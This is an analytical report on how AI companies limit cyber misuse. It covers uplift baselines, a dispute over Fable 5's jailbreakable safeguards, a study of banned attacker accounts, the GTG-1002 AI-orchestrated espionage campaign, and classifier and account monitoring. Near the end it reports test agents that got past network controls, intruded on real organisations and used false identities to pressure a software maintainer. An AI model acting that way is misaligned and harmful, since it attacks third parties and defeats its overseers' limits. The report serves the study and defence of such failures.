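### What other models can already do

In a July comparison, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own computers (TechInformed).

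| Test | Most capable US models, average | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 known browser flaws | 20 | 0 |
| Steps completed on *The Last Ones*, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 |

In July, refusals by the leading US models would have denied an attacker a lot of help with advanced exploits. They would have removed less help with an attack on a weakly defended network, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. How much help a refusal removes is a better reason to treat the two kinds of work differently than their order in the kill chain. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind.

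But the comparison quickly goes out of date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A restriction based on uplift may therefore only delay attackers. AISI considers the delay valuable because defenders with access to the stronger models can use the time to prepare. It also warns that the recent gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advances of April 2026.

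### Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic applies this reasoning to vulnerability finding. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If other models or tools can already find a flaw, Anthropic puts finding it in its low-risk category and generally wants to allow it. Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits in both cases.

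Under the rule, the weight given to a discovery depends on who else could make it. When only Fable can find a flaw, it gives an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere. Once many models can find the flaw, attackers can learn of it in other ways, and a refusal mostly prevents the software's owner from fixing it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same comparison, so a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today. A stage label would be the same in both years, but Anthropic notes that the score changes "because the baseline moved", even though the model behaves the same way.

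This is a sensible way to measure the harm from an answer, but it may be hard for a classifier to apply. When a user asks Fable to check a program for flaws, it may be unclear beforehand what Fable will find. The system could wait for the result, but it would then have to estimate whether other models could have found the same flaws. Fable 5.1's later rule allows searches for flaws in source code and blocks them in compiled programs. This rule is cruder, but it avoids the problem because the classifier can detect the file type.

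The rule also hurts defenders, because the flaws that no other model can find are the ones software owners are least likely to discover without Fable. Anthropic addresses this by offering Mythos to approved organisations, but this leaves out maintainers of small programs who have not applied or do not qualify.

### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

The choice of baseline can have large consequences, as a dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

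According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic called the work routine defensive security and said its safeguards had blocked such requests only as a precaution.

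If those tests were fair, the findings were low-uplift under Anthropic's rule. But the announcement omits how many attempts the weaker models had and whether testers pointed them to the right part of the code. Confirming a known flaw can be much easier than finding it. Anthropic also published its detailed account of the rule in July, after the dispute, so the government was not ignoring an agreed standard.

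The government has said less in public about its reasons. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say there whether weaker models could have found the same flaws. Amazon's findings are known mainly through Anthropic's description, so it is hard to judge how serious the researchers thought they were.

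Even if Anthropic's tests were sound and the flaws in the report were easy to find, the government could reasonably have worried that the same jailbreak might also work for finding harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos. Its draft scale considers how many tasks a jailbreak works on, but scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. If scorers looked only at what a researcher had demonstrated, a harmless demonstration of a dangerous technique could receive the lowest rating, although Anthropic allows scorers to raise the final rating at their discretion.

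The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to one new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

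*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic agreed to block the behaviour even though it had argued, from a comparison with weaker models, that the behaviour gave attackers no uplift. The comparison therefore did not by itself determine what users could do.

### Objections to relying on uplift

Uplift is hard to measure even when nobody disputes the baseline. AISI compares models with human experts by estimating how long each test task would take a person. It has timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so AISI can't use this set to find the limit of the model's ability.

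Old test material can inflate a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the exploit test that CAISI had used for Kimi K3, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the historical flaws. It still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of flaws made public after its training data ended.

A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover serious flaws in phones and databases, but GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones at a similar cost, so the new model added little compared with its predecessor. If companies always compare a model with the last one, many small steps can produce a dangerous model without any single step looking alarming. If they compare it with rivals' models instead, the most permissive company effectively sets the limit for everyone. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would avoid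 both problems, but companies would eventually refuse help that anyone can get elsewhere.

OpenAI does not rely only on comparisons between models. For GPT-6 Astra, it considered scenarios such as an attack on industrial control systems and asked whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for the whole operation. This approach is close to that of Rodriguez and colleagues, and can detect help that looks minor at each stage but adds up over an attack.

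Weak help can also do harm at scale. Suppose a criminal attacks 50 companies by hand and succeeds against 2% of them, or one company. With an agent that has the same success rate, the criminal could attack 1,000 companies and succeed against 20. The agent adds no ability that the criminal lacked, so a test of capability uplift would give no reason to restrict it.

The Zero Energy results show costs falling from one Astra model to the next. Both models could complete the range, but Zorz gives a median cost of $429 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one. Open-weight models can be cheaper still. In July, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

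Rules about which techniques a model may explain do little to limit this kind of harm, since the attacker may already know the technique. A company could limit volume instead, for example by capping how many outside systems an account's agents can scan in a day. Such a cap would hardly affect an administrator checking one retailer's servers, but large testing firms would need an exemption, and a criminal could try to spread the work over many accounts.

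## What banned accounts asked for

Records of misuse show what attackers request from models that companies already offer. If most attackers wanted help with a few stages that ordinary users rarely ask about, a rule based on stage labels would be easier to defend.

Anthropic's record is the most directly relevant because it uses ATT&CK's labels. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cybersecurity rules in its usage policy.

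### How the team labelled the accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the team summarized what the user had done, picked out the tactics and techniques in that summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations. Together, the accounts covered all 14 tactics in that version, and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

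| What the user wanted from Claude | ATT&CK category | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid or weaken defences in any way | Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4% |
| To build attack tools, nearly always malware | Develop Capabilities (technique) | 69% |
| To disguise files or code | Obfuscated Files or Information (technique) | 64.7% |
| To gather data from a computer | Data from Local System (technique) | 55.9% |
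| To disable or tamper with security tools | Impair Defenses (technique) | About 55% |
| To hide malicious code inside a legitimate program | Process Injection (technique) | 30.3% |
| To move between machines in a network | Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

The figures are a poor measure of volume. The average account has about 17 observations and the median account used 16 techniques, so the team seems to have counted each technique roughly once per account. A user who wanted one phishing email could therefore look the same as one who wanted thousands.

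MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic a month after the study period ended, so the figure for it no longer matches any single tactic. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the current version, lists disguised files under Stealth and tampering with security tools under Defense Impairment. At least 64.7% of the accounts would now come under Stealth, and probably about 55% under Defense Impairment.

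Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly to prepare and much less once they are inside a network. Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation, Exfiltration and Impact together make up only 8.7% of the observations. Some common elements of real break-ins, such as attacks on cloud services, are also rare in the data.

But more than half of the accounts have a label for gathering data from a computer, which normally happens after a break-in. One likely explanation is that many users wanted malware that would steal files once it was installed. The team could have labelled these requests by what the malware was for, even though the users were still preparing. The same label would apply to a user telling an agent to copy a victim's files now.

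### A score that adds up

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, which has three parts and ranges from 0 to 100.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled the user seems, what other intelligence suggests, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is, with more points for agents and programming interfaces than for chat |
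| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution and has nothing to do with flaws in a victim's software.

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because a hypothetical attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score instead. They wanted to know which users deserve attention, and multiplication would give a score of zero to some who clearly do. Their two examples are a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself, and a user who deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim yet. If the beginner gets 0 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 15 for possible impact, the sum is 45 but the product is zero.

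Adding the scores makes sense for a watch list, where an investigator can look at each case. But someone with obvious criminal intent who got almost no help from the model could receive the same 35 as someone with no bad intent who got a lot of help. A company deciding whether to refuse a request would probably want to treat them differently. Guru and colleagues point out that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

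### Which stages went with higher scores

The most common tactics and techniques appeared at about the same rate among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users, so they did not distinguish the two groups. These included Defense Evasion, Resource Development (the tactic that includes building malware), and targeted phishing.

Lateral movement was much rarer, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for it had a higher average score, 56.4 compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues report that no other technique predicted high scores nearly as well. The highest-risk users were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use stolen or misused login accounts, extract passwords from an operating system, or install web shells, which let an attacker control a web server from outside. The study reports a similar ratio for remote-access services, but fewer than 12 accounts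 used Claude for those.

A difference of ten points can help a company decide which accounts to examine first, but lateral movement would be a poor filter. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher was 33.5% in the first half of the study period and 56.1% in the second, so at least 279 accounts reached that level. Even if these included all 54 accounts with lateral movement, a company that looked only for lateral movement would have missed four in five of them.

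The link may also come partly from the scoring. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, password theft and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means the formula awards extra points for those techniques, accounts that used them were bound to score higher.

Other features that investigators often rely on predicted the score poorly. The correlation between risk and the number of techniques was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Technical skill was part of the score, and after the team removed it, the correlation between the two was 0.28. However, Claude graded skill from users' prompts and tools, so an expert who gives an agent short, plain orders may look like a beginner.

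Scores were also similar across interfaces. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code, but those who used only chat scored about the same as those who used only agents or the programming interface. This is surprising because the formula gives chat fewer points. Chat-only users must have gained points elsewhere, or the difference in points between interfaces must be small.

The rise in medium-or-higher scores from 33.5% to 56.1% is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues attribute it to users asking for more work inside networks, but say better detection may have contributed. Account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are modest, and they also describe the overall mix of techniques as stable. If many accounts scored just below the medium-risk threshold,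 a small change in behaviour or scoring could have moved them across it.

### Comparing attackers with other attackers

All these findings come from ranking banned users against one another. A refusal rule has to separate attackers from legitimate users, and the study includes no legitimate users.

This limits what either of the main results can show. If only 1% of legitimate security users asked for help building malware, such a request would be strong evidence of an attack, because 69% of the banned accounts have the label for building attack tools. It would be a good basis for a refusal even though it doesn't distinguish the worst attackers from the rest. If half of legitimate security users made similar requests, for instance to test their own defences, the evidence would be weak.

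Only 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which professional testers do routinely. If more than 6.5% of the security professionals who use Claude ask about it, such a request would slightly lower the chance that a security user is an attacker. A company could reasonably treat the request as a reason to look harder at an account it already distrusts, but not as a reason to start distrusting one.

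Anthropic is stricter about defence evasion than about lateral movement, although only lateral movement separated high-risk from low-risk users in the study. This may be because Anthropic's categories distinguish attackers from defenders, while the study compared attackers with one another.

The data are selective even as a record of attackers. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, chosen because the team had enough detail to label them, and they exclude anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Malware is easier to recognise than lateral movement, which can look like an administrator signing in to another server, so the low rate of lateral movement may partly reflect what Anthropic can detect. Attackers may also prefer other tools or a model on their own computers once they are inside a network.

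Anthropic's classifiers help both to find the accounts and to score them, so activity that the classifiers readily detect is more likely to enter the data and may also receive more points for impact. Outside scorers with access to the same conversations could check for this, much as pairs of experts rated CyberDualEval's proofs of concept.

Finally, the data end in March 2026, just before the large advances in cyber capability that AISI dates to April. Attackers may have had little reason to ask Claude to work inside a live network when it often failed at such work, but they have more reason to ask now.

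### The GTG-1002 campaign

The highest-scoring user in the study was GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes was Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the group did. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating and banning accounts, and published its report that November. The group had attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them.

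The campaign is the best-documented example of orchestration, the use of an AI agent to link many attack steps with little human direction. The group built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to Claude agents. The software tracked the whole attack and used the results of one job to choose the next. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also said they worked for real security firms and were testing defences.

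Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, getting in and exploring the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database's contents, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, faster than any person could type.

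The operators kept for themselves the decisions to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, to use stolen passwords for lateral movement, and to choose which data to copy out. These decisions fall close to the boundaries between stages, so the stages mattered to the attackers as points for human control. An attacker who scans a network can still stop unnoticed, but exploiting a flaw may alert the victim. A provider could use the same boundaries to decide when to look more closely at an agent's work.

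Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which limited how much work they could leave to it. This was a 2025 model, so later models may make these errors less often.

The account also names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work at 80% to 90% from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, but its entry relies on Anthropic's reporting and doesn't confirm it independently.

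### What explains the top score

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, though it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration set the group apart from those users. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs, and the group's own development work went mainly into connecting them to Claude.

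The score only weakly supports this argument. The formula has no separate component for orchestration, and 65 of the 100 points are for threat and impact rather than the model's contribution. A state-sponsored group with confirmed victims in government would probably have earned most of those 65 points however it had used Claude. Agents do receive more points for interface, but 80% of the accounts used Claude Code too.

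The details of the campaign are better evidence. Claude could work on several targets at once and keep track of its progress in each attack for days, while people spent minutes on approvals. Without the connecting software, the same 30 techniques would have taken far more of the operators' time, and the operators could probably have attacked fewer organisations. But this is one campaign, and the study's statistics do not measure orchestration across the other 831 accounts, so they can't show that orchestration generally separates high-risk users from low-risk ones.

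A strict stage rule would have had one advantage against GTG-1002, because the operators' false claim to work for a security firm would not have affected it. If Claude had refused everything labelled Lateral Movement or Exfiltration, the group would have had to do those steps by hand or with another model. But Claude would also have refused the real security firms that the operators imitated.

Even this advantage depends on who assigns the labels. MITRE's entry for the campaign, in a version from before October 2026, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, none of them under Lateral Movement, although MITRE writes in its summary that the group moved laterally. MITRE instead records the use of stolen passwords on internal systems under Valid Accounts, a technique that belongs to other tactics. Guru and colleagues, working from Anthropic's records, did label some of the group's actions as lateral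 movement, the sign that best predicted risk in their study. MITRE's technique list for their highest-risk case therefore lacks that sign.

### Orchestration as a gap in ATT&CK

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack, decides where to go next or acts without human approval. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics, and they report that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

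MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for orchestration because it sorts techniques by goal, and orchestration connects actions that serve many goals. An entry under a single tactic would miss most of what orchestration does. Human attackers also must plan and choose each step, but ATT&CK has never needed to list that because they all do it.

MITRE has added several entries that involve AI, though they cover other things. *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes a reconnaissance technique in which attackers ask a model to research their targets. MITRE created the entry in March, before Anthropic published the study. MITRE's examples are APT42, which has used language models to look for official email addresses and research possible business partners, and Kimsuky, which has used them to identify think tanks and experts for targeted phishing.

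Such requests are about as ordinary as any a model receives. A conference organiser might ask for the same list of experts that Kimsuky asked for. MITRE notes that the target can't see much of this activity, as with exploit development. The AI provider can see the request, but may not be able to tell from it that phishing will follow.

Two related entries cover obtaining access to AI tools and generating content, which may include text, images or video made with AI. MITRE used both for GTG-1002, the first because the group had access to Claude Code and the second because Claude documented the attack as it went along. Neither entry covers what Claude decided or how many steps it linked together. Both activities are also common at software companies, most of which have access to a coding agent and use it to write documentation.

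In October 2026, version 20 added more, including direct and indirect prompt injection, which Rees lists among the new Execution techniques. In prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system malicious instructions, either directly or in material the system reads, such as a web page. These entries treat AI as a target or a means of running commands. Rees shows no new technique for orchestration in the columns from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a similar focus. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes work on ATLAS that included practice attacks using prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

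An entry for orchestration would help investigators compare cases, but it would not determine which requests to refuse. Testing firms also use agents to link reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement so they can test large networks cheaply. The retailer's administrator might use an agent to find outdated servers, sign in to each one and install a patch. Orchestration is dual-use, like the techniques it connects, although a long chain of actions gives a provider more evidence of the user's purpose than a single request does.

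### What other companies have seen

*AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a similar pattern in an attack on a water utility, whose office network the intruder entered in January 2026. Claude did most of the technical work, writing attack tools and refining them based on what worked. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that the intruder collected and produced structured reports in Spanish. Dragos found that many of the techniques were well documented in public sources, but highlighted how quickly the models put them to use.

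This evidence supports the argument that orchestration matters more than the list of techniques, and it comes from a company that makes neither model. It also shows that any one provider's records can be incomplete. Anthropic could have seen requests to build and run tools, while OpenAI could have seen requests to organise data and write summaries. Many of OpenAI's customers make requests like the latter every day, and assigning one to an attack stage would require knowing where the data came from.

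Google Cloud describes attackers who use AI as a fast research assistant throughout an attack and are moving towards agents that do more of the work. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that both state-linked and criminal hackers were adopting agents to find victims and get past defences. OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report described attackers who added AI to familiar methods and gained speed but no new offensive abilities. That judgement predates the models that can now break into hardened systems, so it shows how attackers behaved in 2025, not what they could do today.

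Guru and colleagues supplied Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* with 11 of the 12 months of data that they later analysed in Anthropic's study. This overlap makes Verizon's report less useful as a check on the study, because where the two agree about how attackers use AI, they may be describing the same accounts.

Google's record also includes misuse that has no clear place in a break-in. Google Cloud identified more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign, and the breadth of the questions suggested that it was meant to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. The campaign threatened Google's investment in its model rather than a victim's network, so a company that organised all its misuse work by attack stages would have no obvious category for it.

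A further problem is that Guru and colleagues generally treat each account as one actor. Google Cloud reports that attackers now register accounts automatically and buy access to models through intermediaries that hide who they are. If a group spread its work over ten accounts, with one for malware, another for phishing and a third for moving through the network, it could look like ten users with narrow interests and modest scores. The weak correlation between risk and number of techniques would then partly reflect how attackers divide their work. An intermediary creates the opposite error, because one account may carry requests from many unrelated customers and look like a single attacker with unusually broad interests.

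## Monitoring sequences of actions

Stage labels may be more useful for monitoring than for refusal, because monitoring can connect a user's requests over time and a filter that checks one request at a time can't. Many people have an ordinary reason to ask about one stage of an attack, but fewer have a reason to work through most of the stages against the same target.

### How permissible steps add up

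Over two weeks, a user might ask a model for a script that lists the machines on a network, an explanation of a newly announced database flaw, a way to sign in to many servers with one account, and a script that compresses large files and copies them to cloud storage. A retailer's administrator could need all four, and so could a thief who wants the retailer's customer records.

OpenAI built its threat model for GPT-6 Astra around combinations like this. The company assesses risk at the level of an operation or campaign, because a user can assemble an attack from steps that are each permissible and may spread them over several sessions, accounts, products or tools. The worst cases it considers are a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The threat model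 also covers approved customers, who may go beyond their permitted scope or lose control of their accounts to criminals.

A series of requests also gives some evidence about the user. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of the four requests is five times as common among attackers as among other users. If the requests are independent of one another, their effects on the odds multiply:

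odds that the user is an attacker = (1 / 9,999) × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 1 / 16

The chance that the user is an attacker is then about 6%, compared with 0.05% after a single request. But the requests are not independent. A server administrator is likely to make all four, so each further request adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. A monitor that only counted ATT&CK tactics would flag many administrators, and even among the accounts Anthropic banned, the number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. It would help more to know whether all the steps concern one target and whether the user is authorized to access it.

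### The published layers

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of safeguards, some of which see more of a sequence than others.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The current conversation | Decline some or all of the request |
| Real-time classifiers | The model's internal activity and the text of the conversation | Pause or block the answer, or pass the request to an older model |
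| Account review | An account's activity over time | Add monitoring, tighten the blocks, suspend or ban the account |
| Misalignment monitor | An agent's reasoning and actions during a task | Pause or end the task |

In Anthropic's two-step screening, a classifier examines only the conversations that a probe of the model's internal activity has flagged. This reduces false alarms. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless conversations and the classifier wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the system would block one harmless conversation in 1,000. But the classifier can't catch harmful conversations that the probe misses, because it never receives them.

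OpenAI's similar system can pause an answer for a separate check when a classifier that reads GPT-6 Astra's internal activity detects possible harm. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for cybersecurity topics and sends what it finds to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the answer using a "threat taxonomy" and blocks it if the risk is high.

Stage labels could be used here, but OpenAI doesn't name an attack-lifecycle framework when it describes the taxonomy. Its two examples of dual-use work that the system restricts for ordinary users are "scaled agentic vulnerability research" and "chained exploit development". Both concern the early part of an attack, but OpenAI singles them out for their scale and the linking of steps, which stage labels don't record.

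OpenAI's account review considers activity over the longest period. Accounts that exceed a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against an account, even though testers do the same work. For accounts judged higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitoring systems examine more context. The same request for a scanning script might therefore succeed on one account and fail on another. Stage labels could reasonably contribute to judgements of account risk, since they would be one signal among many.

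A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. This only partly solves the problem of many people's requests coming through one account, because it relies on the business to supply honest identifiers, and an intermediary that sells anonymous access has little reason to do so.

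IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories by risk, which determine whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block them. Stage labels have a clearer role in the company's misuse detection. After studying banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was expanding its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. The company was also developing signals for patterns that ATT&CK lacks, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself. Guru and colleagues do not say how much weight a technique carries in these systems, or whether adding the labels improved detection.

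### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about the attacks their safeguards stop than about the people they block by mistake. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to bypass them. An automated attacker that tried to bypass them over up to 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unlike real cyber work.

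OpenAI's Path to Astra reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tests its monitors separately, on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and invented examples. Difficult cases help find weaknesses, but they can't show what share of alerts in everyday use would be mistakes, because everyday traffic has a different mix of cases.

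*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) gives Fable 5's fallback rate, which is how often it hands work to a weaker model, as less than 5%. The figure includes requests about biology and about copying the model's abilities, and some of the legitimate users affected will have asked for work that Anthropic deliberately withholds from the public, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Still, if attackers are much rarer than one user in 20, most of the users affected by a 5% rate would be legitimate.

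Some of those people have complained. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, reported that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These reports date from the model's launch.

None of these figures covers accounts. OpenAI's description of account enforcement doesn't include how many of the accounts placed under stricter limits belonged to legitimate users, which a defender would want to know.

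### Wrongly flagged users and privacy

A mistaken judgement about an account can affect every security request that follows, whereas a mistaken refusal withholds one answer. The judgement may also reinforce itself, because a tester whose request the model wrongly refuses will probably rephrase it and try again, and OpenAI treats repeated attempts as a possible sign of misuse. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and directs defenders to its access programme. The programme helps those who qualify, but others may not know why the model has become less helpful.

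OpenAI warns that its checks may also slow, pause or stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API stop.

Reviewing an account's history also requires a record of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, even if it had previously agreed to keep nothing. It said some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. A security company's stored data might include unrepaired flaws in a client's systems or passwords recovered from a break-in, so keeping it creates a new target for thieves.

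Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic has announced a scheme in which these customers keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that is supposed to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and answers.

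A monitor with less information can usually track less of a sequence. OpenAI's misalignment monitor can't link some API requests into a complete record of a task because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. It can still flag one of these requests, but it can't pause the task. Where OpenAI has promised to keep no data, it can't always explain to a customer why it stopped a conversation. Even a 30-day record would miss the start of an attack as slow as the 12-week tests that European banks undergo.

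### Agents that went outside their tests

An agent can carry out an unauthorised attack even when its user has no malicious intent. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that this had happened while they were testing models' cyber abilities. All three had switched off the usual cyber classifiers for these tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 21 July | 30 July | August |
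| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the agents got past the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the agents affected | Hugging Face's production systems and four accounts on other services | Three organisations' systems, with a further incident found later | An open-source project and several real people |
| How the tester found out | Security alerts | A review of old test records | A security alert |

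OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model had reached Hugging Face's production database. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI found no sign that they had any wider aim. The agents also used one account on each of four other services. On two of them, they only read data.

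The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

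Anthropic later found that its search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up no other case as serious.

The third report, AISI's *Incident Report*, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, in which it used false identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

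These accounts come from the organisations whose tests went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, to examine the models' behaviour, and AISI said it intended to do the same.

### Why scope was the test

In the capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic used, the agents were told to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An exercise may require stealing a password or moving to another server. The same action against a real company is an intrusion, but it has the same ATT&CK label. A monitor that raised an alert for Credential Access would therefore have done so in the successful tests as well as the harmful ones.

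Professional testers get a list of permitted targets before they start. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had not limited where it could look for the hidden information. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to leave the intended scope to solve the challenge.

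Monitoring staff can make the same mistake about scope. OpenAI later reported that a security tool had detected a sweep of its research network on 27 June, nearly two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Defenders often clear an alert once they recognise their own scanner. Here the source was legitimate, but the staff also needed to check whether the test was supposed to be scanning that network.

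OpenAI now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It also concluded that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that someone assessing each weakness separately would not see.

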